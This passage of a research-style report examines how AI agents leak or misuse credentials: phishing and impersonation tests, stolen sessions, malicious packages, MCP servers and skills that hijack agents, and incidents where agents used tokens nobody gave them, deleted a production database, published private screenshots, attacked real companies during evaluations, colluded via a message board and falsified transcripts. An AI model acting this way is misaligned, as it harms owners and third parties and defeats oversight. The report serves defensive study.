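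- Natalie asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira did so, but Doug refused and later warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern. Mira promised to stop complying. The researchers could find no record of the promise in its memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

The agents recognised Sam's fake tags and Natalie's forgery challenge as attacks, but the requests that succeeded looked like office work. In the clearest example, Jarvis disclosed what was in the mail and later protected the mail server's files.

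The study doesn't show which model is better at recognising its owner. The successful impersonations were all of Chris, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira rejected a weaker attack, an email from an unfamiliar address, and the study doesn't report anyone trying the new-channel trick on them.

### Okta's tests

Checking a user ID doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the owner's chat account. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this and other situations on OpenClaw agents running different models. They work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities.

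Their most striking result involved no attacker. They asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. In the email address field, the agent entered everything from its credential store, including a password, an API key and a GitHub token. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so it is a poor guide to how the models in commercial agents would behave. Its instructions had also told it that it could use a credential tool, though not to reveal what the tool held. A harness that checked whether the entry was a single email address would have caught the mistake.

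In the second test, Kirk and Daly prompted an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The agent fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain, the Mac's built-in password store, and sent it to an attacker through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items, so the Mac didn't show another permission prompt. Like the saved approvals in Claude Code, this permission was granted once for convenience and stayed in force when circumstances changed.

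In the third test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker had already taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The agent had full access to the owner's computer, including Keychain. The attacker asked it to retrieve a token for one of the owner's accounts but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be unsafe. The agent praised this caution and displayed the refresh token in a window on the owner's screen. The attacker then restarted the agent, which cleared its context, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted a screenshot showing the token in the chat.

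Like the new channel in the false Chris case, the restart removed the history that might have made the model suspicious. Checking the sender's account would not have helped, because the messages came from the right one. If the agent had needed approval through a prompt on the computer itself before reading Keychain, the attacker could not have given it unless the agent could also click on the prompt. The test assumes that the attacker controls the owner's command channel to an agent with a shell, and someone in that position can already do most of what the owner can. It therefore mainly shows that a model's own caution is a weak last line of defence.

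Agents running on Claude often noticed suspicious requests, especially after repeated attempts. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. In another test, the agent gave out the refresh token for a Gmail account and immediately advised the user to revoke it. One agent became so wary that it wouldn't explain how it stored a session token until it was reminded that the method was public. Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran each test, so readers can't calculate refusal or leak rates.

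They conclude that companies should manage agents as identities and control their access centrally, and add that identity providers such as Okta are well placed to help. That is a sales argument, but their advice to withhold secrets that an agent doesn't need is sound whichever products a company buys.

### Logging in as the owner

An attacker who takes over the owner's account with the AI company can give the agent orders directly, as in Zenity's attack on Claude accounts. If the owner has connected Gmail and GitHub to the agent, the attacker can use both within the limits the owner set, although he never receives the tokens. Any approval request from the harness appears on the attacker's screen.

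A thief may not need the owner's password. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, session cookies and keys from an infected computer, and people often install them by accident with pirated software. Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that a thief can load a stolen session token into a specialised browser and continue the owner's session. The thief can also route traffic through another computer to hide a suspicious change of location.

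A stolen API key is less useful for impersonation, because it lets the thief run the AI company's models at the owner's expense but normally gives no access to the mailbox connected to her account. Most of the reported losses are financial. Kirk describes a software architect with an unauthorised bill for $25,000 and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Okta describes a stolen key that cost an AI testing company $600,000 in credits. In Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface*, the security company CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's AI account.

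These cases suggest that many thieves want cheap computing more than the owner's correspondence. But owners eventually notice a huge bill, whereas they may see nothing unusual when a thief quietly searches their mailbox. A privacy officer told Axios that security teams expect agents to work at odd hours, which makes a thief using an employee's AI account harder to spot.

SOCRadar points out in *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) that developers have more to lose from an infostealer, because it also copies the credentials their coding agents use locally. If a developer changes her passwords on the infected computer, the malware will send the new ones to the thief too, so she has to clean or replace the computer first.

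### Counting stolen sessions

Okta examined data that a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta counted the login tokens for each provider and checked how many had expired.

| Provider | Distinct login tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
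| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta concludes from this that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, which is true only if every Google login counts as one. Google uses the same login for all its services, so most of these people may never have used its AI products. Anthropic's tokens, which are a better measure, were on about 7% of the machines. OpenAI stores its logins in a different format and is missing from the table. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens in a separate search and attributes most of them to OpenAI.

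Even an unexpired token may not work, because the provider or the owner's employer may have cancelled it. Sellers also give away data to attract paying subscribers, and they probably keep the most valuable accounts for sale. Okta found 24 API keys that were still valid, which is firmer evidence, but they come from the same small sample.

SOCRadar, which sells monitoring of stolen data, reports a much larger figure of more than 3.1 million credential records for OpenAI alone in 2025. This figure counts records rather than people, and many of the records are probably duplicates or old passwords, because the data came from about 704,000 machines, an average of more than four OpenAI records per machine.

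SOCRadar's totals are also inconsistent. Its figures for OpenAI and the next three platforms add up to about 3.6 million. Its quarterly figures are 953,000 for the first quarter, 553,000 for the third and 857,000 for the fourth. The second quarter's figure was between those of the first and third, so the year's total was at most about 3.3 million. SOCRadar seems to have counted records in one set of figures and accounts in the other.

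The quarterly figures may still roughly show the trend. They fell 42% between the first and third quarters, after police disrupted Lumma, the most widespread infostealer, but had largely recovered by the end of the year. CrowdStrike's figure in Axios, an 89% rise in attacks, doesn't measure this trend because it combines attacks on AI systems with attacks that only use AI. None of these companies reports how many of the stolen accounts had a mailbox or code repository connected.

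## What can a malicious package or add-on take from an agent?

Software normally runs under the account of the developer who installs it, so it can read almost every file she can. If there is an agent on the same machine, a malicious package can also use the agent's stored tokens, which harnesses keep in files with predictable names. It can also use the agent itself, which will search the disk when asked in plain language, even by a script.

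When the freelance developer adds a package to a project, npm downloads it and all the packages it depends on, most of which she has never heard of. By default, npm also runs any installation scripts they contain. Such a script can reach nearly everything her agent's shell can reach, because operating systems mainly protect users from one another and do much less to separate one user's programs. Agents also install packages while they work, so she may not have chosen the package herself.

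### Five hours of LiteLLM

Malware can take an agent's keys without involving a model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from more than 100 providers, so a computer that runs it often holds several providers' keys. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. According to Okta, these versions installed a file that ran a script whenever Python started. The script collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, CI secrets and command history, then sent them to the attackers' server.

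The script sent no instructions to any model, so resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. The harm depended on where the keys were and how long they stayed valid. Okta points out that many were probably long-lived bearer tokens in configuration files.

The malicious versions reached only people who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC and had not pinned an earlier version. Okta estimates hundreds of thousands of downloads, based on 96 million in the previous month. That monthly rate works out to about 700,000 downloads in those hours, but this includes projects that had pinned a safe version and automated builds that held nothing of value. The attackers claimed to have taken more than 300 gigabytes of data but offered no proof. Okta has a commercial interest in the case because it sells a service that replaces stored keys with short-lived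 tokens, but its explanation of the theft doesn't depend on that product.

### A pull request title at Nx

The "s1ngularity" attack did involve agents. It targeted Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces the project's advisory, which gives a detailed timeline.

On 21 August 2025, the Nx team added a CI workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It inserted each title into a shell command, so any command in a title would run. Someone pointed this out on X that night, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but older branches still contained it. On 24 August, an attacker apparently opened a pull request against one of them and used the workflow's GitHub token to start the project's release job with altered code. That job sent the attacker the token for publishing Nx on npm.

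The Nx attack resembles the Cline attack in that a stranger's text led to a publishing token, but in the Nx attack an ordinary shell ran the text and no model read it. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) instead attributes the attack to the phishing of package maintainers in mid-September, but the Nx timeline contradicts both the method and the date.

The attacker published the first malicious versions at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August. npm removed most of them at 10:44 p.m., but two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning. Some victims didn't use Nx in any project, but their code editor had an Nx extension that installed the newest version of Nx just to check the version number. Opening the editor was enough to install a malicious version.

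According to Strumpflohner in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own post-mortem, the malicious releases lacked the signed proof of origin that Nx had attached to its recent releases. The missing proof helped the team work out what had happened, but npm still let people install packages without it.

### Asking the victim's own agent

Once installed, the package ran a script that collected environment variables and the victim's GitHub and npm tokens. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in the same account and uploaded the data there, where anyone, including the attacker, could download it.

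The script also looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and gave it a written request to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and list their locations. The script then tried to upload those files. The harness could not detect that the request came from a script, because the script was running as the owner.

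Paul McCarty of Safety Cybersecurity told Okta that this was a new form of "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on the machine. An agent can adapt its search to each computer, whereas ordinary malware needs a list of places to look. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, adds that the technique may also avoid detection but gives the malware more ways to fail.

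It often did fail. Wiz and GitGuardian (2025) both examined the data that the malware had published:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Material examined | Data from over 1,000 victims | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| What the tools produced | Uploaded files in 250 cases | A file list on 95 of 366 machines |
| Secrets published | Over 2,000, verified | 2,349, about half of them valid |

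GitGuardian and Wiz both report that the tools succeeded about a quarter of the time, but they seem to be measuring shares of different groups. GitGuardian's 95 machines are 26% of those where the script tried to use an agent. Wiz's "under a quarter of cases" appears to be a share of all victims, including those with no agent installed. If so, nearly half of the agents in Wiz's sample produced something.

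Most of what the agents produced was worthless. Many searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in more than 20,000 uploaded files. The attack exposed over 2,000 secrets, so the agents contributed roughly 5% at most, and ordinary code took the rest.

GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, and suggests these may be a valuable defence. Some agents said the request looked like credential theft. Refusals play a smaller role in Wiz's breakdown, where Claude refused almost a quarter of requests and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the harness confined the agent to its working folder. Other agents failed because they had no credit left, were not logged in, or needed a one-time confirmation before they would run without approvals.

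The limit on folders is the better protection because it doesn't depend on how the request is worded. The attacker rewrote his request several times within a few hours. One version presented the search as authorised security testing, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. But a plain request to list a computer's configuration files contains nothing suspicious, since a developer might ask for the same list. These results describe the agents of August 2025. A more capable agent might recognise the theft more often, but one that missed it would probably search better.

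### Ten thousand private repositories

The GitHub tokens did far more damage than the agents' file lists. GitHub took down the public repositories, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the exposed tokens still worked more than a day later. On 28 August, the attackers began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in these repositories, about 35 times as many as in the first wave, and 11,168 of the new secrets were valid.

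GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% still worked, but many npm tokens remained valid. Three weeks later, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages, and Datadog Security Labs reports that its operators used tokens that victims of the Nx attack had never replaced to get into more projects.

### A hidden copy of every email

A package can also be one of the agent's own tools. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers and the code that runs when the model uses the tool. The harness adds the description and the result to the model's context, but normally not the code.

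In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was copying its users' emails to its author. Businesses use Postmark to send mail such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had published an official server, and a developer copied the code and put it on npm under the same name. In version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, he added one line that put his own address in the BCC field of every outgoing message. He didn't reply to Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm, as The Hacker News (2025) also reports. Copies already on users' machines could still send him mail.

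The server added the extra recipient after the model had submitted the email, so the agent received no instruction to copy the messages, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the added line as giving one. An approval prompt would have shown the owner only the recipients the model had entered. The mail service's records showed the extra address, and Koi advises users to search for it there.

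The author's code ran inside the tool that was allowed to send the mail, so each message went out with the owner's permission and he didn't need to steal a credential. A copied password-reset email could still have given him access to someone else's account if he used the link before the recipient did.

Koi's estimate of the damage is weak. Koi guessed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, which gave 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, little more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. Many of those downloads were probably automated.

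The code is not in dispute, but how the package attracted users is less certain. Koi says fifteen harmless versions earned developers' trust before the malicious sixteenth. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that is right, few people can have come to rely on it, and its familiar name probably did more to attract them than its record.

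### Skills from ClawHub

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular job. It is usually a folder with a text file of instructions and some scripts. The harness puts the instructions in the model's context, and the model follows them and runs the scripts when the job comes up. A malicious author can therefore attack through the instructions, through the scripts, or by using one to set up the other.

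Many harnesses run these scripts directly on the owner's machine, with access to her files and environment variables. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through the accounts where the agent is already logged in. The owner grants this authority by installing the skill, so the skill's author doesn't need a trick to use it, unlike the user of Hardy's compiler.

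ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. Around the start of February 2026, Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov checked all 2,857 skills on it with help from his own OpenClaw agent, SC Media reports. He found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 listed other software as a prerequisite, which was actually Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs, according to The Hacker News (2026). They were named as tools for tasks such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos.

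The false requirement was an instruction to install software, which either the owner or an agent with a shell might follow. Koi counted skills, so its figure doesn't show how often either happened. Once the infostealer was running, it no longer depended on the agent.

Other researchers reached different totals. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports a count from 5 February that traced 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Because so few people uploaded so much, these percentages describe what ClawHub listed, and an owner who installed only popular skills may have faced a much lower risk.

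### Careless skills and malicious ones

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that most skills that leak credentials do so by mistake. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, on 12 February 2026.

The researchers narrowed the sample in stages. A keyword search discarded skills that never mentioned credentials. Automated analysis of the instructions and code then kept 3,156 in which a secret might reach a log, a file or the network. The researchers ran each of these six times with Claude Code on an isolated machine stocked with fake, individually marked credentials. Three runs were ordinary, and in the other three the material the skill processed contained planted instructions. They kept a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run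 with planted instructions. Three reviewers then read the remaining 1,427 and compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do.

They cleared 907 skills, which had sent credentials only where their stated job required it. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate problems. The reviewers judged 437 of these skills careless and 83 malicious. The careless ones had four kinds of problem, and some had more than one:

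| Problem | Instances | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| The skill prints a secret in its output | 1,007 | 352 |
| The author left a secret in the code or documentation | 249 | 107 |
| The skill passes a secret in a command or web address | 110 | 77 |
| The skill leaves a secret in a temporary file or command history | 5 | 5 |

Programmers often print values while testing their code and forget to remove the print statements. In an ordinary program, the output appears on the user's own screen, but in an agent it also enters the model's context, and someone may persuade the agent to repeat it. One skill for Google's office applications printed both the access token and the refresh token after login.

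Chen and colleagues count this as a leak, but a thief would still have to get the secret out of the agent. A secret in a skill's published code is already available to everyone who downloads the skill, so the 107 skills in the second row may matter more than the 352 in the first. Printed secrets mostly belong to the user, while those left in the code usually belong to the skill's author.

Malicious skills relied less on logs. Of the 83, 55 gave an attacker some form of remote control over the machine, and 34 disguised their code. One advertised weather forecasts in the instructions the model read, while its script sent the user's credential file to an outside address.

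Some of the headline claims are stronger than the data support. Chen and colleagues write that 76.3% of cases, or 397 skills, can be detected only by analysing instructions and code together. But their automated analysis flagged only 111 skills on both grounds, so it must have flagged at least 286 of the 397 from the instructions or the code alone. Reviewers did need both to decide whether a leak was part of the skill's advertised job. The paper also reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, but 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were included only because planted instructions triggered a leak.

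They also found signs of AI-assisted coding in the history of 77 of the 107 skills with secrets in their code. They take this as evidence that coding assistants spread bad habits, but they don't report the share among skills without secrets, which could be just as high.

Only 0.5% of the SkillsMP sample was malicious, compared with 12% of ClawHub in Koi's audit. The figures are compatible because the SkillsMP study looked only for skills that mishandle credentials and ran each one for at most two minutes, so it could have missed code that waits longer before acting. A handful of accounts had also uploaded skills to ClawHub in bulk shortly before Koi's audit.

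SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after Chen and colleagues reported them, and skill authors fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the code. But people share skills by copying repositories, and a fix to the original doesn't change the copies. The researchers found the removed credentials in more than 50 copies. One malicious payload appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

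## When do agents use credentials that nobody gave them for the task?

Most documented cases begin when an agent gets stuck because a service rejects its login or the agent lacks a tool. The agent then looks for another way to finish the task, finds a working credential it can access, and uses it.

Suppose the freelance developer asks her assistant to update a client's test website, but the password in the project folder has expired. A human contractor would probably ask her for the new password, but the assistant searches the laptop and finds an SSH key she keeps for the client's live site. The key also works on the test server, so the assistant logs in and finishes the job.

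Neither the server nor the harness checked whether she had meant the key for this task. The assistant also had little evidence of her intent, because a key she left for the agent looks much like one she left there without meaning the agent to use it. Coding agents often have to use passwords they find in configuration files, so a model that assumes it may use any credential it can open will often be right.

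Here the agent misuses a credential without an attack, and often without a leak. A filter for planted instructions would not catch this, because the developer's request contains none, and when no secret has leaked, a scanner for published secrets would find nothing on GitHub. In the NordLayer case, by contrast, an employee suggested the alternative token to the assistant.

### Someone else's GitHub token

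AI companies publish a system card with each major model to report how the model behaved in tests. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported "overly agentic" behaviour when the model operated a computer, but judged that this did not affect its decision to deploy it. Claudius Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* retells two cases from Anthropic's internal testing.

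In one case, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's personal access token, and used it. In the other case, the model needed information from an internal knowledge base and had no tool for reaching it. It found a Slack token on the machine and used it to message a Slack bot. Neither action did much damage, according to the retelling. But GitHub attributes a pull request to the token's owner, so a colleague's name could end up on work she had never seen.

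Neither case shows how often the model does this. Anthropic's main behavioural audit ran about 2,400 simulated investigations per model and scored, among other things, how often the model ignored explicit constraints. Anthropic warns that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. A separate review of the model's training found no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising actions that weren't roughly aimed at solving the task. That is reassuring about hidden goals, but such a review could easily miss a model using a colleague's token to open a pull request, because that action is aimed at solving the task.

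*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and the number rises with later cards, from one for Opus 4.6 to seven for Opus 4.7 and thirteen for Mythos Preview. METR took only incidents that a card described in enough detail, so a company that discloses more gets a longer list, and the increase doesn't show that newer models overstep more. The catalogue also includes cheating on tests and other behaviour, and METR doesn't count the credential cases separately. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

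### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The database held customers' live data. The agent came from the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the agent, the hosting company Railway and an industry that he said promises safety faster than it delivers it.

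By his account, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It had no credential for this, so it searched the files and found a token in one unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system gave it far broader permissions, including deleting production volumes. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the volume was gone, along with the backups Railway stored inside it.

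The agent used a token that nobody had given it for the purpose, and it was also wrong about what the volume contained. The second mistake could have destroyed the same data even if the agent had used its own token.

Railway's account differs from Crane's more on the recovery than on the deletion. At first Crane had only a three-month-old backup, and his customers lost reservations and new sign-ups just before a weekend. Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Crane's claim that the agent deleted every "volume-level" backup can still be true, because the off-site copies were separate. Accounts of the recovery differ. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping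 to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but also predicts that a full reconstruction will take weeks. That estimate probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway also changed its service to delay deletions. The change is consistent with Crane's complaint that there was no safeguard between the request and the loss, but it doesn't confirm his account of how the agent came to make the request.

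Crane's account of which file the agent opened and which token it sent relies partly on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. The agent also wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* rightly advises caution about details that a chatbot reported about itself. A model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from the record in its context, and it is likely to produce a confession if a distressed owner demands one. The session log and Railway's own records are much better evidence of the file and token used.

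The Verge also reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have rejected the request regardless of the agent's judgement.

### Screenshots of a billing system

An agent can also misuse a credential that its owner did give it. Developers often ask coding agents to prove that a visual fix works, and the natural proof is a screenshot attached to the pull request. GitHub accepts these images only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the screenshots in a public repository instead.

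Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* describes a problem that Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to a billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots there showing a utility company's billing records. The security team didn't notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and published outside the company's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow Labs got in touch.

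The developer's login allowed the agent to create repositories, so no password had to leak. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team has little reason to look.

Agents did not improvise all of the 13,000 image uploads. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Glow Labs says that the agent found the tool at several large organisations, but elsewhere a developer may have installed it without realising that anyone could download the pictures. One agent's workaround can also spread to other agents. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features weeks or months from release.

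Glow Labs then reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5, on a test version of the game Minesweeper in a private repository. When the agent couldn't attach its screenshots, it reasoned that they had to be hosted somewhere else and created a new public repository for them, which nobody had suggested. The reproduction makes Glow Labs' explanation of the real cases convincing, but neither it nor the count of images shows how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many met the same obstacle and asked the developer what to do.

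### Three companies that were not part of the test

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had used credentials at real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have had no internet connection, but the agents reached it through a configuration error at Anthropic and software flaws at OpenAI.

These tests differ from the cases above because the task was to break into something. Anthropic's models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Taking credentials from the practice target would have been legitimate. The prompt falsely said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did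 when they reached real companies instead of the practice target.

| Model | What it did with credentials | When signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took application and infrastructure credentials from a company and got into a database of production data | Recognised this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems | Argued itself back into believing in the simulation |
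| Internal research model | Read credentials that a company's application had left exposed | Stopped |

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early in its reasoning, when it wrote that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was fake and never revisited the question. It concluded this partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the sites' security certificates, and partly because the year on the computers was 2026, but both the certificates and the year were genuine.

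Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found these incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model would misuse a credential if it had the chance, because most of the runs probably never involved contact with a real company. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public products, though they had their normal safety training.

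Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt misinformed the models, and a person told that everything within reach is part of a game might also take the credentials. This explains the early part of each run well, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic points out that only its most recent model stopped, but concedes that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

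### Tokens at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had been using other people's tokens for two months before the break-in. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. On 13 May, an agent searched the internet for a protein database file it needed but couldn't find it. It guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used a stranger's token for the site, which was already exposed online, to look for it there. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site.

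The agents also misused a credential they had been given. OpenAI had given them a shared login to a server from which they could install software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another in files on the server, although they should have been working separately.

The test behind the July incident was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the board for the other agents. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected more credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal chat. They used one of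 these to change a private repository and open a draft pull request, which started a CI workflow. The pull request was never merged, so Hugging Face's released software was unaffected.

OpenAI's data support the idea that blocked tasks drive this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Working time may explain part of the gap, since agents given longer to work were also more likely to join the board, and hard tasks take longer.

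Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

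Wijk and colleagues found that the agents used the stolen access mainly to try to learn how the test scored its answers, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a solution, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face.

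The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say these tools were often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report or investigate the events of May.

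### Bad judgement, or too much in reach

One explanation for these cases is that agents judge authority badly and assume they may use any credential that works. The other is that owners and developers left too many credentials within reach, and that an agent that found no spare tokens would have stopped or asked.

Most of the damage happened because the credentials had too few limits on what they could do. A token limited to domains would have saved PocketOS's database, and a login that couldn't create repositories would have kept the billing records private. But missing limits don't explain why an agent looks for credentials it wasn't given, and an agent that keeps looking will test each limit in turn. In early July, OpenAI took its compromised package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new work. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had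 a new message board by the next day.

Poor judgement covers two faults. Mythos 5 was wrong about the facts, and better information might have stopped it. Opus 4.7 and many of the agents at OpenAI had the relevant facts and went ahead anyway. OpenAI offers a plausible explanation for this. During training, its models were sometimes rewarded for finishing a task after getting round an obstacle in a way nobody intended, which made them more likely to do it again. In one training run used to produce the model that led the attack, probing beyond the task's bounds became more frequent as training went on.

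OpenAI nevertheless calls the July incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The attack was unusually large, but the use of a stranger's token was less unusual. The 13 May agent also used one, working alone on a task that involved finding a protein file and had nothing to do with hacking.

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn sees the same persistent problem across the industry. "The labs have multibillion-dollar incentives to not make the models like this," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, yet they still fail. Because the behavior recurs at several companies, it is less likely to come from a quirk of one company's training. The recurrence is weaker evidence against missing limits as the cause, since the companies also run similar tests with similar safeguards switched off.

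A controlled comparison could separate the two readings. Researchers could give one model the same blocked task many times, with the same token in reach, and change one thing at a time. In some runs, a note beside the token would name its owner and purpose. If the model then left the token alone, the cause had been missing information, whereas using the token after reading the note would show poor judgement. In other runs, the harness would offer a way to request access, to test whether the agent takes credentials only when it has no approved route. Researchers would also need to count the runs in which the agent saw the token and asked before using it, a number missing from every case above.

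After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. If the instructions alone explain the drop, the model can respect a boundary once someone states it, but if the harness explains most of it, the model's judgement may be no better than before.

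Outsiders would need access to the models to run such comparisons. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither at OpenAI. The model that led the attack was no longer available to the company's researchers either.

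## How often do these attacks succeed in controlled tests?

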